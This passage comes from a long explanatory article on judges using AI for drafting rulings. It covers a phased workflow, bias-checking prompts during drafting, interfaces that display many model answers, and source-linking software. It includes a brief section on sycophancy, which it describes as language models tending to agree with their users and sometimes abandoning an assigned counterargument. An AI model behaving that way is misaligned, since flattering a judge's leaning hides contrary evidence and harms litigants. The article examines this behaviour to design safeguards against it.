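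This requires a second reading, which a court could reserve for motions that depend on disputed facts. Practice Source's *The Pragmatic Court, Part 2*, a repost from Schlegel's newsletter, notes that not every judge has a law clerk. Judges without one would have to certify their own analysis, which solves the problem of order but leaves them with no second reader to disagree.

### What a neutral memo leaves out

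The best evidence against the neutral memo comes from Schlegel's own chambers. In *The Tool Followed My Instructions. My Clerk Understood the Assignment*, Schlegel describes giving a request for review to a new AI tool connected to real legal authorities. He instructed it to verify the parties' citations, do its own research, summarise the record and build a timeline before writing a memo without a recommendation. The memo was careful and balanced, with no obvious hallucinations. His law clerk then said she thought the matter was moot, and she was right that the court no longer had a live dispute to decide.

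The memo was neutral between the parties, but it rested on the assumption that there was still something to decide. Schlegel considered adding a step for mootness and similar threshold questions. His 2025 guide includes a check of jurisdictional requirements, but in Phase 7, after the model has drafted the ruling. Running that check earlier would help with this kind of mistake, but not with the next issue that nobody thought to put in the instructions. He therefore concludes that a person still has to use judgment when reviewing the file.

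The memo also depends heavily on what the parties chose to argue. Schlegel writes in his newsletter that it should set out the issues as the parties frame them. If the forklift driver's lawyer overlooked the email, a memo built from the briefs would probably omit it too. eDiscovery Today's *The Judicious Judge's Guide to Generative AI and LLMs* (2026) summarises a later guide that Schlegel and Rodriguez wrote with three others. That guide lists timelines and issue lists among the promising uses of AI, and weighing evidence among the inappropriate ones. But a timeline entry reading "3 March: manager decides to dismiss" also weighs evidence, because it takes a position on when the manager decided.

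All summaries leave things out, including those that clerks write, so a court can't avoid the problem by banning AI memos. Omitting the recommendation at least removes the answer a judge would be most likely to anchor on. The Phase 3 question about facts that one party ignores should also expose some omissions. But the main protection is that somebody has read the file without the memo and can notice what the memo omits. The mootness story is one anecdote, and it supports Phase 1 more than it supports any particular way of writing a neutral prompt.

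### A draft for one side

From Phase 5 onwards, the model writes reasons for a fixed outcome, as in Shenzhen, so Schlegel's warning about prompts that signal a conclusion fully applies. His procedure addresses this problem reasonably well, because the judge sees the best counterargument in Phase 3 and supplies the reasons in Phase 5. A judge who can't supply them has reason to reconsider the decision. But the protection is limited, because a judge could type "no genuine dispute of fact" and let the model expand those five words into three pages. The counterargument also responds to the trial court's ruling or the parties' briefs, and the procedure doesn't require anyone to test it against the finished draft.

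A court could fix this by repeating the Phase 3 prompt after Phase 7, this time asking what the losing side would say is wrong with the draft ruling. The judge should ask in a new session where the draft is the only sign of the chosen result. But Schlegel says judges can leave on ChatGPT's "Reference Chat History" feature, which carries context from one conversation to another. The feature saves repetition, but it could also carry the judge's conclusion into a review meant to be independent.

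### Trying it on judges

No one seems to have tested the workflow in a trial. Schlegel's Phase 9 asks chambers to track whether AI reduced drafting time, led to fewer revisions and improved clarity, and to compare AI-assisted rulings with others for consistency. These measures are useful to an office, but they can't show that judges decide better. If judges follow Schlegel's advice and use AI mostly in simpler cases, those rulings should look good whether or not AI helped. Fewer revisions could mean better drafts or less careful reading.

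A trial would need to compare the locked tools with the same tools left open, since a comparison with no AI would mix the effects of the locks and the software. Judges in both groups would work through the same simulated files. Some files would contain a planted problem, such as an uncited email or a moot claim, and others would lead to a sound draft. Researchers would count how many problems the judges found and how many sound drafts they spoiled, which gives *c* and *u* in the earlier inequality. They would also record each judge's provisional answer, the time spent reading before certification and the total time. They would repeat the exercise after six months to see whether certification had become automatic.

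Using simulated files would make the trial much smaller. Suppose 10% of real rulings contain a serious error and the locks cut this to 7%. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 1,350 rulings in each group, and someone would have to determine whether each ruling was right. If judges normally miss half the problems planted in simulated files and the locks cut that to 30%, a little over 90 reviews per group would be enough, or more if each judge reviewed several files. *An AI Playground for the Courts* (Ho and Martin, 2026) proposes a secure, judiciary-run sandbox for testing the most advanced models. The sandbox could host such a trial without putting anyone's case at risk.

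## Judge Braswell's proposal for questions during drafting

Schlegel's locks control when a judge can open each tool, but they include almost no questions about the judge's own reasoning. Maritza Dominguez Braswell, the magistrate judge in Colorado, wants software that asks such questions. In an August 2026 article for Thomson Reuters, she argues that a ruling is built from dozens of small choices, which she calls "micro-judgments", such as which filing to read first, how to order the events and which precedent fits best. Each choice makes some conclusions easier to reach and others harder to see.

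Judges rarely notice these choices. A clerk frames the issue in a bench memo, the judge accepts the frame, and later neither can say how it shaped the ruling. Braswell thinks AI can make this worse, because a system that returns a finished analysis makes all these choices in seconds and shows none of them. She considers that far more dangerous than hallucinations. But she also thinks software could show judges their own reasoning while they can still change it.

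### Four checkpoints

Braswell proposes that the tool pause only on the choices most likely to change the direction of the decision, because commenting on every choice would make the important ones easy to miss. She gives four examples.

| Checkpoint | What the tool does | What the judge might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Asks the judge to state the issue, then shows the parties' versions next to it | The judge has adopted one side's wording |
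| First instinct | Records the judge's lean after a first pass and shows it later | Later reading never put the lean at risk |
| Past decisions | Looks for patterns in the judge's earlier rulings | Similar cases came out differently |
| Assumed facts | Lists facts the judge seems to assume and whether the record supports them | A "fact" rests on one party's word |

The assumed-facts checkpoint resembles the Assumptions prompt that Ghosh and colleagues tested, which had promising but weak results. The past-decisions checkpoint is the hardest to get right, because one judge's record is a small sample. Suppose judges in a court grant 60% of employers' motions for summary judgment on average. A judge with no tilt towards employers would still grant 16 or more out of 20 about 5% of the time, so among twenty such judges we would expect about one to have a record that looks tilted.

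Braswell already tries to get some of this from ordinary tools. *Reimagining justice* (Butler, 2026) reports that she asks for contrary views, or tells the tool to answer only after asking questions that might expose the user's bias. She worries, for example, that a request for the legal framework in a discrimination case may draw more on articles by defence lawyers, because larger firms publish more. She says that checkpoints she sets up herself work inconsistently and depend on the judge remembering to ask for them, so she wants vendors to build them in.

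### The forklift motion at two checkpoints

Suppose the judge in the forklift case has read both briefs and opens the software. It first displays the question, "In one sentence, what question decides this motion?" The judge types, "Can an employer go ahead with a dismissal it decided on before the employee complained?"

The software then displays the company's version of the question, "whether an employer must abandon a planned dismissal because the employee has since complained", and the driver's, "whether a jury could find that the manager decided after the complaint". It adds, "Your question is closer to the company's. What does it take for granted?"

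The judge might notice that the answer to the question as typed is obviously yes, but only because the question assumes the disputed date. To answer the driver's version, the judge has to look at the evidence. The similarity doesn't prove that the company's brief influenced the judge, since one side's framing may simply be better. If the driver had conceded the date, the company's question would be the right one to ask.

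Asking before showing is sensible. *Biased and Biasing* recommends the same order for crime scene investigators, who should form a hypothesis from the scene before hearing the police's theory. But this judge has already read the briefs, so the checkpoint can reveal the briefs' influence but can't prevent it.

At the end of the first pass, the software displays a prompt for the judge to record which way they lean and how strongly. The judge types, "Grant, about 75% sure", and the software saves the note. Three weeks later, after the hearing, the judge has a draft that grants the motion. The software shows the note again, with the question, "What have you read since then that counted against this, and where does the draft deal with it?" The judge might realise that everything they have opened since the first pass came from the company's exhibits. Or the judge might point to a paragraph on the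 email of 24 March, in which case answering the question takes a few seconds and does no harm.

Braswell suggests that a perfect match between a judge's first instinct and final analysis could mean either confidence or untested bias. A match in a single case is almost no evidence either way, because if a judge's first instincts are right 80% of the time, even a flawless review would leave 80% of them unchanged. Fifty matches in a row would be more informative, because a flawless review would leave all fifty unchanged only about once in 70,000 times (0.8 to the power of 50). But if the first instincts are right 95% of the time, the chance of such a run is about 8%. The judge would therefore need to know how often those instincts are right, which most people overestimate. Wistrich and Rachlinski (2017), in *Implicit Bias in Judicial Decision Making*, report that 35 of 36 judges in one group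 ranked themselves above the median at avoiding racial bias.

### Arguing against one's own view

The questions in the forklift example ask the judge for reasons against a view the judge already holds. Psychologists call this "consider the opposite". *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (Mussweiler and Strack, 2000) reports a test of it on working professionals. An experimenter took a ten-year-old Opel to 60 German car mechanics and dealers, mentioned his own guess of either 2,800 or 5,000 marks, and asked what the car was worth. With half of them, he added that a friend thought his figure was too high (or too low), and asked for reasons against it.

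The experts could inspect the car and knew its mileage, but the guess still influenced them. Those who heard the high figure valued the car at 3,563 marks on average, against 2,520 for those who heard the low one. Among experts who first gave reasons against the figure, the averages were 3,130 and 2,783. A single question that didn't reveal its purpose shrank the gap by two-thirds, from 1,043 marks to 347. The question worked much better than warnings have, and Wistrich and Rachlinski recommend the technique to judges. They suggest that a judge who finds it difficult appoint a law clerk as devil's advocate.

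A smaller experiment in the same paper is less encouraging. Mussweiler and Strack asked 31 students to estimate the chances of political events, such as Chancellor Kohl winning the next election, after seeing a random figure of 20% or 80%. Some listed arguments that the event would happen, some listed arguments that it would not, and some listed none. The arguments moved estimates in the direction they supported, but did not significantly change the gap between people who saw 20% and people who saw 80%. This suggests that listing arguments shifts an estimate without removing the anchor's effect. The shift helps when it counters a bias, but it makes a sound first view worse. Mussweiler and Strack acknowledge this danger in a note.

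A court also does not know how large the original bias is. A meta-analysis quoted by Palo Alto University estimated large anchoring effects in legal decisions but also found signs of publication bias, journals' tendency to publish striking results and leave out the rest.

Experiments on criminal investigations are closer than pricing a car to deciding whether a witness could be lying, and their results are mixed. Lenz, Zohrevand and colleagues (2026), in *What happened and what proves you wrong?*, gave 293 current and future German police officers the facts of a real Dutch case in which a court convicted an innocent man. After a first assessment, the officers read new evidence that he could not have reached the park before 17:27, although the crime was over by 17:34. Some officers listed how the new evidence supported their first assessment, and others listed how it contradicted it.

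Looking for contradictions did not change how guilty the officers thought the man was, but it did lead them to propose more steps that could prove their theory wrong. The lack of effect on their view of his guilt may be weak evidence against the technique, since people in a pilot study did not clearly suspect the man more than some unknown person, and so had less bias to correct. For a judge, the change in next steps could be the more useful result anyway. The driver's best evidence is on page 1,140, so a checkpoint that gets the judge to search the record is useful even if it doesn't immediately change the judge's opinion.

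The wording of the question seems to matter too. Lenz and colleagues cite an experiment by O'Brien in which people who were explicitly told to disprove their first theory became less biased, but people who only came up with alternative theories did not. A tool should therefore show the judge a specific question, such as "What is the best evidence that the manager decided after 20 March?" A general invitation to consider other views would probably reduce bias less.

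### When the AI is the devil's advocate

Software could also supply the opposing argument itself. In *Beyond Recommender* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), 140 online participants sorted 20 short news items into business, entertainment or politics, answering once before they saw the AI's help and again afterwards. As a "recommender", the AI named a category and highlighted words for and against it. As an "analyzer", it showed evidence for and against every category without choosing one. As a devil's advocate, it always highlighted evidence against the participant's first answer, even when its own prediction matched that answer, and pointed to an alternative. The AI was right on 90% of the items for some participants and 65% for others.

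With the better AI, the recommender produced significantly more correct final answers than either of the other roles. With the weaker AI, the analyzer produced the most, but the difference was significant only against the devil's advocate.

Ma and colleagues conclude that the devil's advocate consistently reduced over-reliance while increasing under-reliance. The evidence for reduced over-reliance is stronger with the weaker AI, where people over-relied significantly less on the devil's advocate than on the recommender. With the better AI, they report a significant reduction only relative to the analyzer. The better AI was also wrong on only 2 of the 20 news items, so that result depends on how people handled those two.

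In the pilot studies, people got about 80% of the items right, so an AI that always objects would attack a correct answer about four times out of five, which explains the extra under-reliance. Its objection is no evidence that the person is wrong, because it appears every time, just as the *Loomis* warning was identical for every defendant. A judge could still learn from the quality of the objection. If the best case against granting the motion is an email from the manager asking the personnel office about his options, the judge should worry, but if it is a complaint about the wording of a timesheet, the judge can be more confident. This works only if the model searches the record properly and the judge reads the result, whereas the participants saw highlighted words and had no record to search.

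Participants were reluctant to keep using the devil's advocate, whichever AI they had. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), an LLM played the same role in group discussions. One junior member felt less alone in disagreeing. A senior member found the LLM useful at first but tended to ignore it as the discussion went on. These are two interview comments, so they show only that both reactions occur. Judges may also come to ignore an AI's objections, since they are the senior people in their chambers and would see such objections far more often.

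### A model that agrees with the judge

LLMs tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people like to hear that they are right. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) cites work by Jain, Park and colleagues finding that the context of an interaction often makes this tendency stronger. Braswell's checkpoints would supply plenty of context, because the software would have the judge's framing, initial leaning and past rulings.

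Instructing a model to disagree may not be enough. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), an LLM told to persuade people of an assigned answer sometimes conceded to them instead. The researchers dropped the six questions with the most concessions from a later experiment. Some of the assigned answers were wrong, so conceding may occasionally have been honest. But a devil's advocate that concedes early is worse than none, because the judge overcomes a weak objection and feels confirmed in the conclusion.

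Good design can prevent much of this. The system can store the note "Grant, about 75% sure" in an ordinary database and withhold it from the model until the judge has finished the analysis. When the model writes an objection, its instructions can present the conclusion as a party's argument and ask for the best reply, without revealing that the judge agrees with it. Before buying a system, a court could test for the problem by running the same file through it twice, once with a note leaning towards "grant" and once with a note leaning towards "deny", and comparing the two chronologies. If the email of 24 March appears in only one, the judge's opinion is affecting the evidence the judge sees. The court should repeat each run several times, because a model's output can vary even when the note stays the same.

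### Questions from outside the briefs

Braswell herself raises several risks, including that a tool that points out gaps could lead the judge beyond the record and the parties' arguments. To address this, she suggests restricting checkpoints to something like the parties' submissions.

How strict this limit is depends on what counts as a submission. If only the briefs count, the tool would miss an email that the driver's lawyer had overlooked, just as a memo built only from the briefs would. Under Rule 56 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge deciding a summary judgment motion need consider only the materials the parties cite, but may consider anything else in the record. The tool could therefore search the whole 1,800-page record, but nothing outside it.

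Fairness to the company is a separate problem, because its lawyers have never had a chance to explain the email. Wistrich and Rachlinski warn that views a judge hears privately from staff can have too much influence, since the parties can't challenge them. The same is true of a question from software. The judge can raise the email at the hearing or ask both sides for a short written response. It may turn out that the manager was asking about someone else.

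### Hardened instincts, false comfort and delay

A judge who writes down a first instinct may become attached to it. *Recipe for Bias* (O'Brien, 2009), a law review article on prosecutors, cites research showing that once people take a position, they give priority to defending it. They question evidence against it and read ambiguous evidence as support. Overcoming Bias' *The Butler Did It, of Course!* describes an experiment by O'Brien and Ellsworth in which people read a police file and named a suspect halfway through. Almost everyone chose the obvious one, and they still tended to suspect that person after the second half made someone else a stronger suspect. In a follow-up, the bias fell when the researchers asked people why their suspect might be innocent.

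So when a judge records a leaning such as "Grant," the tool should ask that day for the best reason against it, rather than only storing the answer and showing it again three weeks later. It should also ask how sure the judge is, because it is easier to retreat from 75% than from an unqualified answer. Braswell accepts that a badly built checkpoint could reinforce an instinct instead of testing it, but her sketch of this checkpoint doesn't include a request for counter-evidence.

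She also worries that judges will wrongly believe they have dealt with a bias. They may well do so, since judges are poor at sensing what has influenced them. In one experiment that Wistrich and Rachlinski describe, administrative law judges set damages for a secretary whose employer had fired her. The median award was $6,250, but it rose to $50,000 when the secretary had testified that someone on a television court show received $415,300. In a separate group of appeals judges, 87% said admitting this testimony would have been harmless error.

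A tool can avoid encouraging this confidence by never displaying a tick or the word "passed", and by stating which parts of the file it searched. Braswell says that courts should validate the design rather than presume it works. This validation should happen before anyone is required to use the tool. *Debiasing Strategies and Judicial Decision-Making* proposes making the use of debiasing techniques, including decision-support tools, a professional duty in some circumstances. That seems premature for checkpoints that nobody appears to have tried on judges.

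Braswell wants a well-designed checkpoint to take seconds and to appear at natural pauses. A judge can type which way they lean in that time, but can't search 1,800 pages for the best evidence against that view. The tool could use the answers to quick questions to determine when to ask slower ones. The judge would state the issue in one sentence every time, and the tool would ask for more only if that sentence closely tracked one brief or the draft depended on one witness. This would also help keep judges from becoming habituated to the questions, which is a risk whenever a question is repeated.

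Vendors may not want to build even that. Braswell concedes that checkpoints add friction, and that products with more friction do worse on the measures companies use to judge them. Most recent research also aims to reduce friction. In *Cognitive Agency Surrender*, Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026) used software to classify 1,223 papers on how people interact with AI, and put 67.3% of those from early 2026 in the group that tries to make AI smoother to use. Braswell argues that vendors build what buyers demand, so courts should put checkpoints in their purchasing requirements.

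### Who else could read the first instinct

Before these tools, a judge's first instinct usually left no trace, or at most a note in the margin. A tool that stores it creates a dated record that the judge leaned towards the company before hearing argument, which the company's opponent would want to use on appeal. Analysts could also use thousands of these records to predict which arguments work on which judge. Braswell treats the records like a judge's notes and draft opinions, and says that nobody should keep them as a dataset or use them to build profiles.

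She points to France, which has banned judicial analytics even when they use only published rulings. Article 33 of its 2019 justice reform law forbids reusing the identity data of judges and court clerks to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their professional practices, with a penalty of up to five years in prison. The Constitutional Council upheld the ban, reasoning that profiling could lead to pressure on judges or to litigants shopping for a favourable court.

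Both reasons apply more strongly to first instincts than to rulings. A ruling is a public act that people are entitled to criticise, and critics of the French ban can fairly object that it makes bias harder to expose. People have no similar right to scrutinise a judge's first reaction to one brief. But the ban is an imperfect model for protecting such reactions, because it restricts what people may do with judges' identities and doesn't deal with private notes. Read literally, it might even cover Braswell's past-decisions checkpoint, which analyses a named judge's practices, even though only that judge reads the analysis.

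American law protects deliberation more directly. In 2012, the highest court of Massachusetts recognised an absolute privilege for judges' thought processes in reaching a decision, including those recorded in non-public materials. That seems to cover a stored lean. Other courts give less protection. In 1986, the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit held that the privilege for communications between judges and their staff was only qualified, and that it had to yield to a committee investigating a judge's conduct. A privilege also doesn't stop hackers, or prevent a vendor from reusing customers' data if its contract allows it.

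Deleting the record protects judges best, so the court could keep the notes on its own servers, bar the vendor from reading them, and delete each lean when it issues the ruling. Judges could then no longer compare their first leans with their final decisions over the long run, unless the software kept a tally without case names, such as "47 kept, 3 changed". Even a tally could embarrass a judge, so only that judge should be able to open it. Wistrich and Rachlinski expect judges to resist audits of their decisions for fear that innocent inconsistencies will look like bias. If judges expect anyone else to read their first leans, many will type "no view yet" every time, and the software will have nothing to show them later.

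## Interfaces that show a judge several AI answers at once

Braswell's checkpoints show judges how their own reasoning developed. A judge may also need to know how consistent the model's answers are, because an LLM can answer the same question differently each time. As it writes, it calculates a probability for each possible next fragment of text and usually chooses among the likely ones partly at random. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. A chat window shows the user only one of the answers the model could have produced.

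Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman argue in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help* that showing a judge a single AI answer makes that answer look more certain than it is. The judge may anchor on one fluent reply without knowing whether nine more attempts would have agreed with it. To check, the judge would have to open a new chat for each attempt, paste in the question and copy every reply into a single document, which few judges have time to do.

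The three Harvard researchers want courts to use "AI-resilient" interfaces, which help people notice a wrong or unsuitable output and recover from it. Their main example is ChainForge, a free, open-source program. The user enters one or more versions of a question, chooses the models and the number of answers, and collects all the answers with one click. ChainForge can save the questions and answers in a timestamped file that other people can open and check.

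*Supporting Sensemaking of Large Language Model Outputs at Scale* (Gero, Swoopes and colleagues, 2024) introduced Positional Diction Clustering, a method that helps people read multiple answers by matching sentences that have similar wording and appear at a similar point in different answers. One view puts the answers in a grid and gives matching sentences the same colour. Another lists matching sentences under each other and greys out any word that repeats the one directly above it.

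The choice of view could matter in the forklift case. Suppose one AI chronology includes "The manager testified that he decided on 3 March" and another includes "The manager decided on 3 March". The grid might give both sentences the same colour, although only the second presents the disputed fact as settled. In the list, the second sentence would have "The manager" in grey and the rest in black, so the judge would be more likely to notice the difference.

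### Is a trampoline landscaping?

Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge on the Eleventh Circuit, brought this kind of AI use to national attention in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company* (2024). James Snell had installed an in-ground trampoline, and the judges had to consider whether his insurance covered the work as "landscaping". Newsom thinks courts should read legal texts according to their ordinary meaning. He spent hours on the question and got little help from dictionaries, then asked ChatGPT and Google's Bard.

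He wrote in a concurrence, a separate opinion by a judge who agrees with the outcome, that both models' answers indicated the work "just might be" landscaping. The case was decided on a point of state law, so the answers didn't affect who won. In March 2025, Nielsen and colleagues asked the same question of GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, which is from the family of models that replaced Bard.

| Model | Who asked | Number of answers | Is it landscaping? |
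|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Newsom | 1 | Yes |
| Bard | Newsom | 1 | A matter of opinion |
| GPT-4 | Nielsen and colleagues | 10 | 8 yes, 2 leaning yes |
| Gemini 1.5 | Nielsen and colleagues | 10 | 10 leaning no |

Newsom's conclusion that both companies' models agreed had held for less than a year. It may have been out of date when the court published it, because Google had replaced Bard with Gemini three months earlier. Newsom mentioned the replacement but did not report what Gemini answered. His appendix reproduced the chats but gave little information about when he ran them.

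In Nielsen and colleagues' results, all ten GPT-4 answers were on one side and all ten Gemini answers were on the other. Nine more chats with ChatGPT would therefore probably have made Newsom more confident, which makes doubtful their suggestion that collecting more answers might have alerted him to the problem. The disagreement was between models, and Bard's reply had already given him a hint of it. A side-by-side display might have made that reply harder to pass over, and a saved set of questions would have made it easy to try Gemini before the opinion came out.

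The rerun also used only one wording of the question. Other wordings might have revealed disagreement within a single model that repeating the question did not. Both models are now old, so the table is better evidence of how quickly an AI answer can go out of date than of what current models would answer.

### Did a robber restrain the cashier?

Newsom was more ambitious in *United States v. Deleon* (2024). Joseph Deleon had pointed a gun at a shop cashier, taken money from the register and left, all within about a minute. Federal sentencing guidelines recommend a longer sentence when a robber has "physically restrained" a victim. Newsom agreed that precedent required the longer sentence but wanted the full court to reconsider that precedent.

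He asked three models for the ordinary meaning of "physically restrained", ten times each. He reasoned that if the answers shared a "common core", one could be more confident that they were correct. The core he found was that restraint requires tangible force, applied through bodily contact or a device. Under that definition, the gun had restrained the cashier psychologically but not physically.

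This result held in a rerun. Nielsen and colleagues collected ten answers each from GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5, nearly 2,000 words in total, and their software highlighted a similar core definition in all thirty. A larger run with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced the same core definition.

The highlighting can show that thirty definitions resemble each other, but a judge still has to determine whether pointing a gun meets them. Answers that share the highlighted core can support either side. Three of Claude's ten answers contrasted physical restraint with the psychological kind, which helps Deleon. Several others counted confinement to a space as physical restraint, and a prosecutor could argue that a gun confines a cashier to the area behind the counter.

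### Ten answers from one model

Ten matching answers from one model are more like one witness answering the same question ten times than ten witnesses agreeing. They come from the same training, so if it produced a mistaken association, all ten may repeat it. Under Newsom's standard, however, matching answers count as if they came from different witnesses.

Asking a model the same question more times gives a better estimate of how it tends to answer. If it gives the same answer ten times out of ten, we can be 95% confident that it would answer differently no more than about 26% of the time, since 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. A hundred identical answers would lower that limit to about 3%. Neither figure estimates how likely the answer is to be wrong.

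When an interface shows a judge several AI answers, most of them can be wrong in the same way, as a logic puzzle illustrates. Keira and Clarissa have brothers, and Olive has a sister. Keira is the oldest child in her family, while Clarissa and Olive are the youngest in theirs. Which of them has an older brother? The answer is Clarissa. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman, 2025) reproduces ten GPT-4 answers to this puzzle, and eight of them start by naming Keira. A judge who went with the majority would choose Keira, who can't have an older brother because she is the oldest child.

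Answers can also match because a model tends to favor one answer, whether or not it is correct. Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond One Output*, asked a model to name a Greek god or goddess and kept getting Zeus, even at high temperature, a setting that makes output more random. They also cite research that found substantial repetition across different models. Agreement between GPT-4 and Claude is therefore better evidence than agreement between two GPT-4 answers, but weaker evidence than agreement between two people who worked separately.

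Nielsen and colleagues accept this objection, warning that consistent answers can still be wrong and that repetition can make people more likely to believe a false statement. Disagreement between answers is more useful to a judge, because it means that at least one answer is wrong or that the question is open to argument.

### How people read several answers

In interviews for a study by Swoopes and colleagues, some participants said that agreement among ten GPT-4 answers made the model seem more reliable. One participant also took differences between the answers as a sign of how much the model knew. The study had 19 participants, nearly all graduate students, who looked at one answer, ten plain answers, and ten answers with similar sentences highlighted. The three displays produced no statistically significant differences in workload, trust or how human the AI seemed, but with so few people,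 the study can't rule out a moderate effect on trust in either direction.

Better displays help people find differences between AI answers. In Gero and colleagues' experiment, 24 graduate students compared 25 answers from GPT-3.5 with 25 from GPT-4. They listed more differences with the highlighting tools than with a plain list, and spent 9.7 minutes on the task with the tools and 8.8 with the list. On an easier task, choosing and editing one of nine draft emails, the tools made no significant difference to speed or success. So a judge comparing two drafts may gain little from special software.

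Reif and colleagues tested a more compressed display. Their program, GROVE, merges many answers into one diagram, in which the answers share a path where their wording matches and branch where it differs. In three online experiments with 47, 44 and 40 people, participants examined AI-written descriptions of monsters and places for a fantasy game. They were 12 percentage points more accurate with the diagram than with a plain list when deciding which of two sets of descriptions was more varied. For detailed questions, such as which name appeared most often or which prompt had produced a sentence, they were more accurate with the list, by 6 points when examining one set and by 10 points when examining two. A judge could use a diagram to see whether the answers vary, but should read the text to find out how they differ.

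None of these three experiments measured whether people accepted fewer wrong answers. The closest evidence comes from *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), in which people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation was inconsistent. Those inconsistencies were within a single answer, but the result suggests that a visible contradiction can make people stop and check. Lower trust alone may not reduce reliance. In *PaperTrail* (2026), a display of claims and evidence lowered 26 participants' trust in an LLM without significantly changing how much they relied on it.

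*JudgmentLens* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), the study closest to courts, tested a display that shows one interpretation instead of several rival ones. The tool is meant for people without legal training who need to understand a court's judgment. It lays out the facts, evidence and reasoning, and links each AI explanation to the passage it came from so that the reader can check it. Sixteen people in China used both the tool and an ordinary PDF. With the tool they finished faster, reported less effort and felt they understood the decision better, but their scores on comprehension questions did not reliably differ.

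Saving time without an obvious loss of understanding would be useful, but a study of 16 people could easily miss a modest loss. The gap between how much people felt they understood and how much they showed they understood is more worrying for a judge, who has to decide when to stop reading.

### Do judges ask AI about the hardest questions?

Newsom consulted the models about "landscaping" because he was stuck. Nielsen and colleagues suspect that other judges will do the same, using AI most on questions where the law gives no clear answer. They base this on a 1984 theory by George Priest and Benjamin Klein, who argued that disputes with an obvious winner tend to settle, so the cases that reach judgment are unusually close. The hypothesis applies to questions that are hard to decide, not to work that is merely tedious.

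If they are right, a tool's average accuracy will overstate its accuracy in chambers. Suppose 80 of every 100 legal questions are easy and 20 are hard, and a model answers 95% of the easy ones and 65% of the hard ones correctly. Its overall accuracy is 89%. But if judges consult it on 8 of the easy questions and 12 of the hard ones, its accuracy on those 20 is 77%, so its error rate roughly doubles. A judge who is already unsure may also struggle to notice the errors.

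The evidence so far on whether judges turn to AI more when uncertain is indirect. Nielsen and colleagues cite a laboratory study in which people planning trips turned to AI more when uncertain, and research in which child protection workers relied more on an algorithm in uncertain cases. Newsom's opinions add little, since he may have picked difficult cases to demonstrate the method. Xavier Rodriguez, the federal judge in Texas, by contrast has AI draft rulings only in areas of law he knows well.

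To test the first half of the hypothesis, researchers would need complete logs of the questions judges put to AI and a sample of similar questions they answered without it. Published opinions wouldn't be enough, because judges don't disclose all their AI use. Several experienced lawyers could answer each question independently, without knowing which ones went to the AI, and their disagreement would measure the question's difficulty. If the hypothesis is right, the lawyers would disagree more on the questions that judges gave to the AI.

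The second half is that AI is less dependable on such questions. Researchers could put all the questions to several models in several wordings and count how often the answers conflict. Conflict alone can't show how often a model is wrong, so they would also need some difficult questions with a defensible answer, perhaps ones that a higher court later settled, provided the models had not seen that ruling. Consistent answers can also be misleading. In the trampoline test, each model gave nearly uniform answers to a question that had kept a federal judge busy for hours.

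### Choosing the question

A judge can also influence the answers by choosing what to ask. Pruss and Allen (2025), in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, argue that LLMs move a judge's discretion over ordinary meaning into the choice of model, prompt wording and context, rather than removing it. They expect "LLM-shopping" to replace shopping for a helpful dictionary. In 2022, for example, a Florida judge struck down a mask mandate on public transport after choosing between two dictionary senses of "sanitation". The judge preferred the sense of cleaning things to the sense of keeping them clean, which the mandate would have fit.

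Requiring every judge to use the same model and prompt would make the answers more consistent. Pruss and Allen reply that the discretion would then pass to the developers who chose the training data and shaped the model's answers, and would be even harder to see.

Their deeper objection is that determining ordinary meaning takes more than knowing how people talk. Judges ask what a *reasonable* reader would understand, and someone has to decide which context that reader would consider. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), Supreme Court justices who all claimed to follow ordinary meaning disagreed about whether a 1964 ban on sex discrimination protects gay and transgender workers, partly because they disagreed about whether the attitudes of 1964 were relevant. Collecting more AI answers could not settle that, because whoever writes each prompt has to choose whether to include those attitudes.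 An article in Lawfare likewise argues that AI shifts the moral and political choices in constitutional cases without eliminating them.

Nielsen and colleagues share many of these doubts, and argue that judges who use AI anyway should do so in a way others can inspect. An archive would help expose LLM-shopping only if it included the failed attempts. Software that makes it easier to ask questions also makes shopping easier. With three models and five wordings, a judge has 15 combinations to try. If each had an independent 20% chance of supporting the judge's preferred reading, at least one would do so about 96% of the time.

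A court could limit selective reporting by requiring the judge to commit to the models and wordings in advance, save every answer, and let both sides comment before the ruling. But those rules wouldn't address Pruss and Allen's point that choosing the context is part of deciding the case.

### Looking for the answer that differs

The objection is weaker when the judge asks what a file contains. In the forklift case, the email of 24 March is on page 1,140 regardless of anyone's view of ordinary meaning. If each AI chronology had a 20% chance of including the email, a judge with one chronology would probably never see it. If the judge had ten chronologies and their omissions were independent, there would be an 89% chance that at least one included it.

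To benefit, the judge has to look for the entry that appears only once, not for what the answers share. GROVE makes this harder because its slider fades words found in only a few answers, so it would fade the email. Gero and colleagues' list view suits the task better because a sentence with no match stands alone.

Showing a judge ten chronologies would not help if they all relied on the same failed search, so the software should repeat the search with different terms as well as rewrite the summary.

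The judge should also avoid asking the AI ten times whether to grant the motion. Nine answers of "grant" and one of "deny" would look like a panel's vote and could anchor the judge more strongly than a single draft, even if none of the ten took the email into account.

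## Learned Hand in Los Angeles and Michigan: linking each sentence to its source

Comparing ten AI answers takes time, and a busy judge may prefer a single draft that is easy to check. Learned Hand, a company named after a famous American judge, sells courts software that links the statements in a draft to their source documents. Shlomo Klapper, a former federal appeals court clerk, founded it in 2024.

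According to Legaltech Hub's product directory entry *Learned Hand AI*, the software extracts facts from the record, identifies the disputed issues and organises both sides' arguments under the legal standard for the type of motion. It then drafts a research memo, an analysis of one issue or a proposed order. It can also draft a tentative ruling in a judge's style, using samples of that judge's writing.

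Klapper told the Los Angeles Times that a feature called Deep Verify checks every sentence of a draft order against its sources. When a statement cites a precedent, the software is meant to confirm that the case exists, the page number is right and the decision supports the statement. The judge can click on a statement to open its source.

Most of what the public knows about the two California tests comes from CalMatters' *California judges are testing a new AI clerk*.

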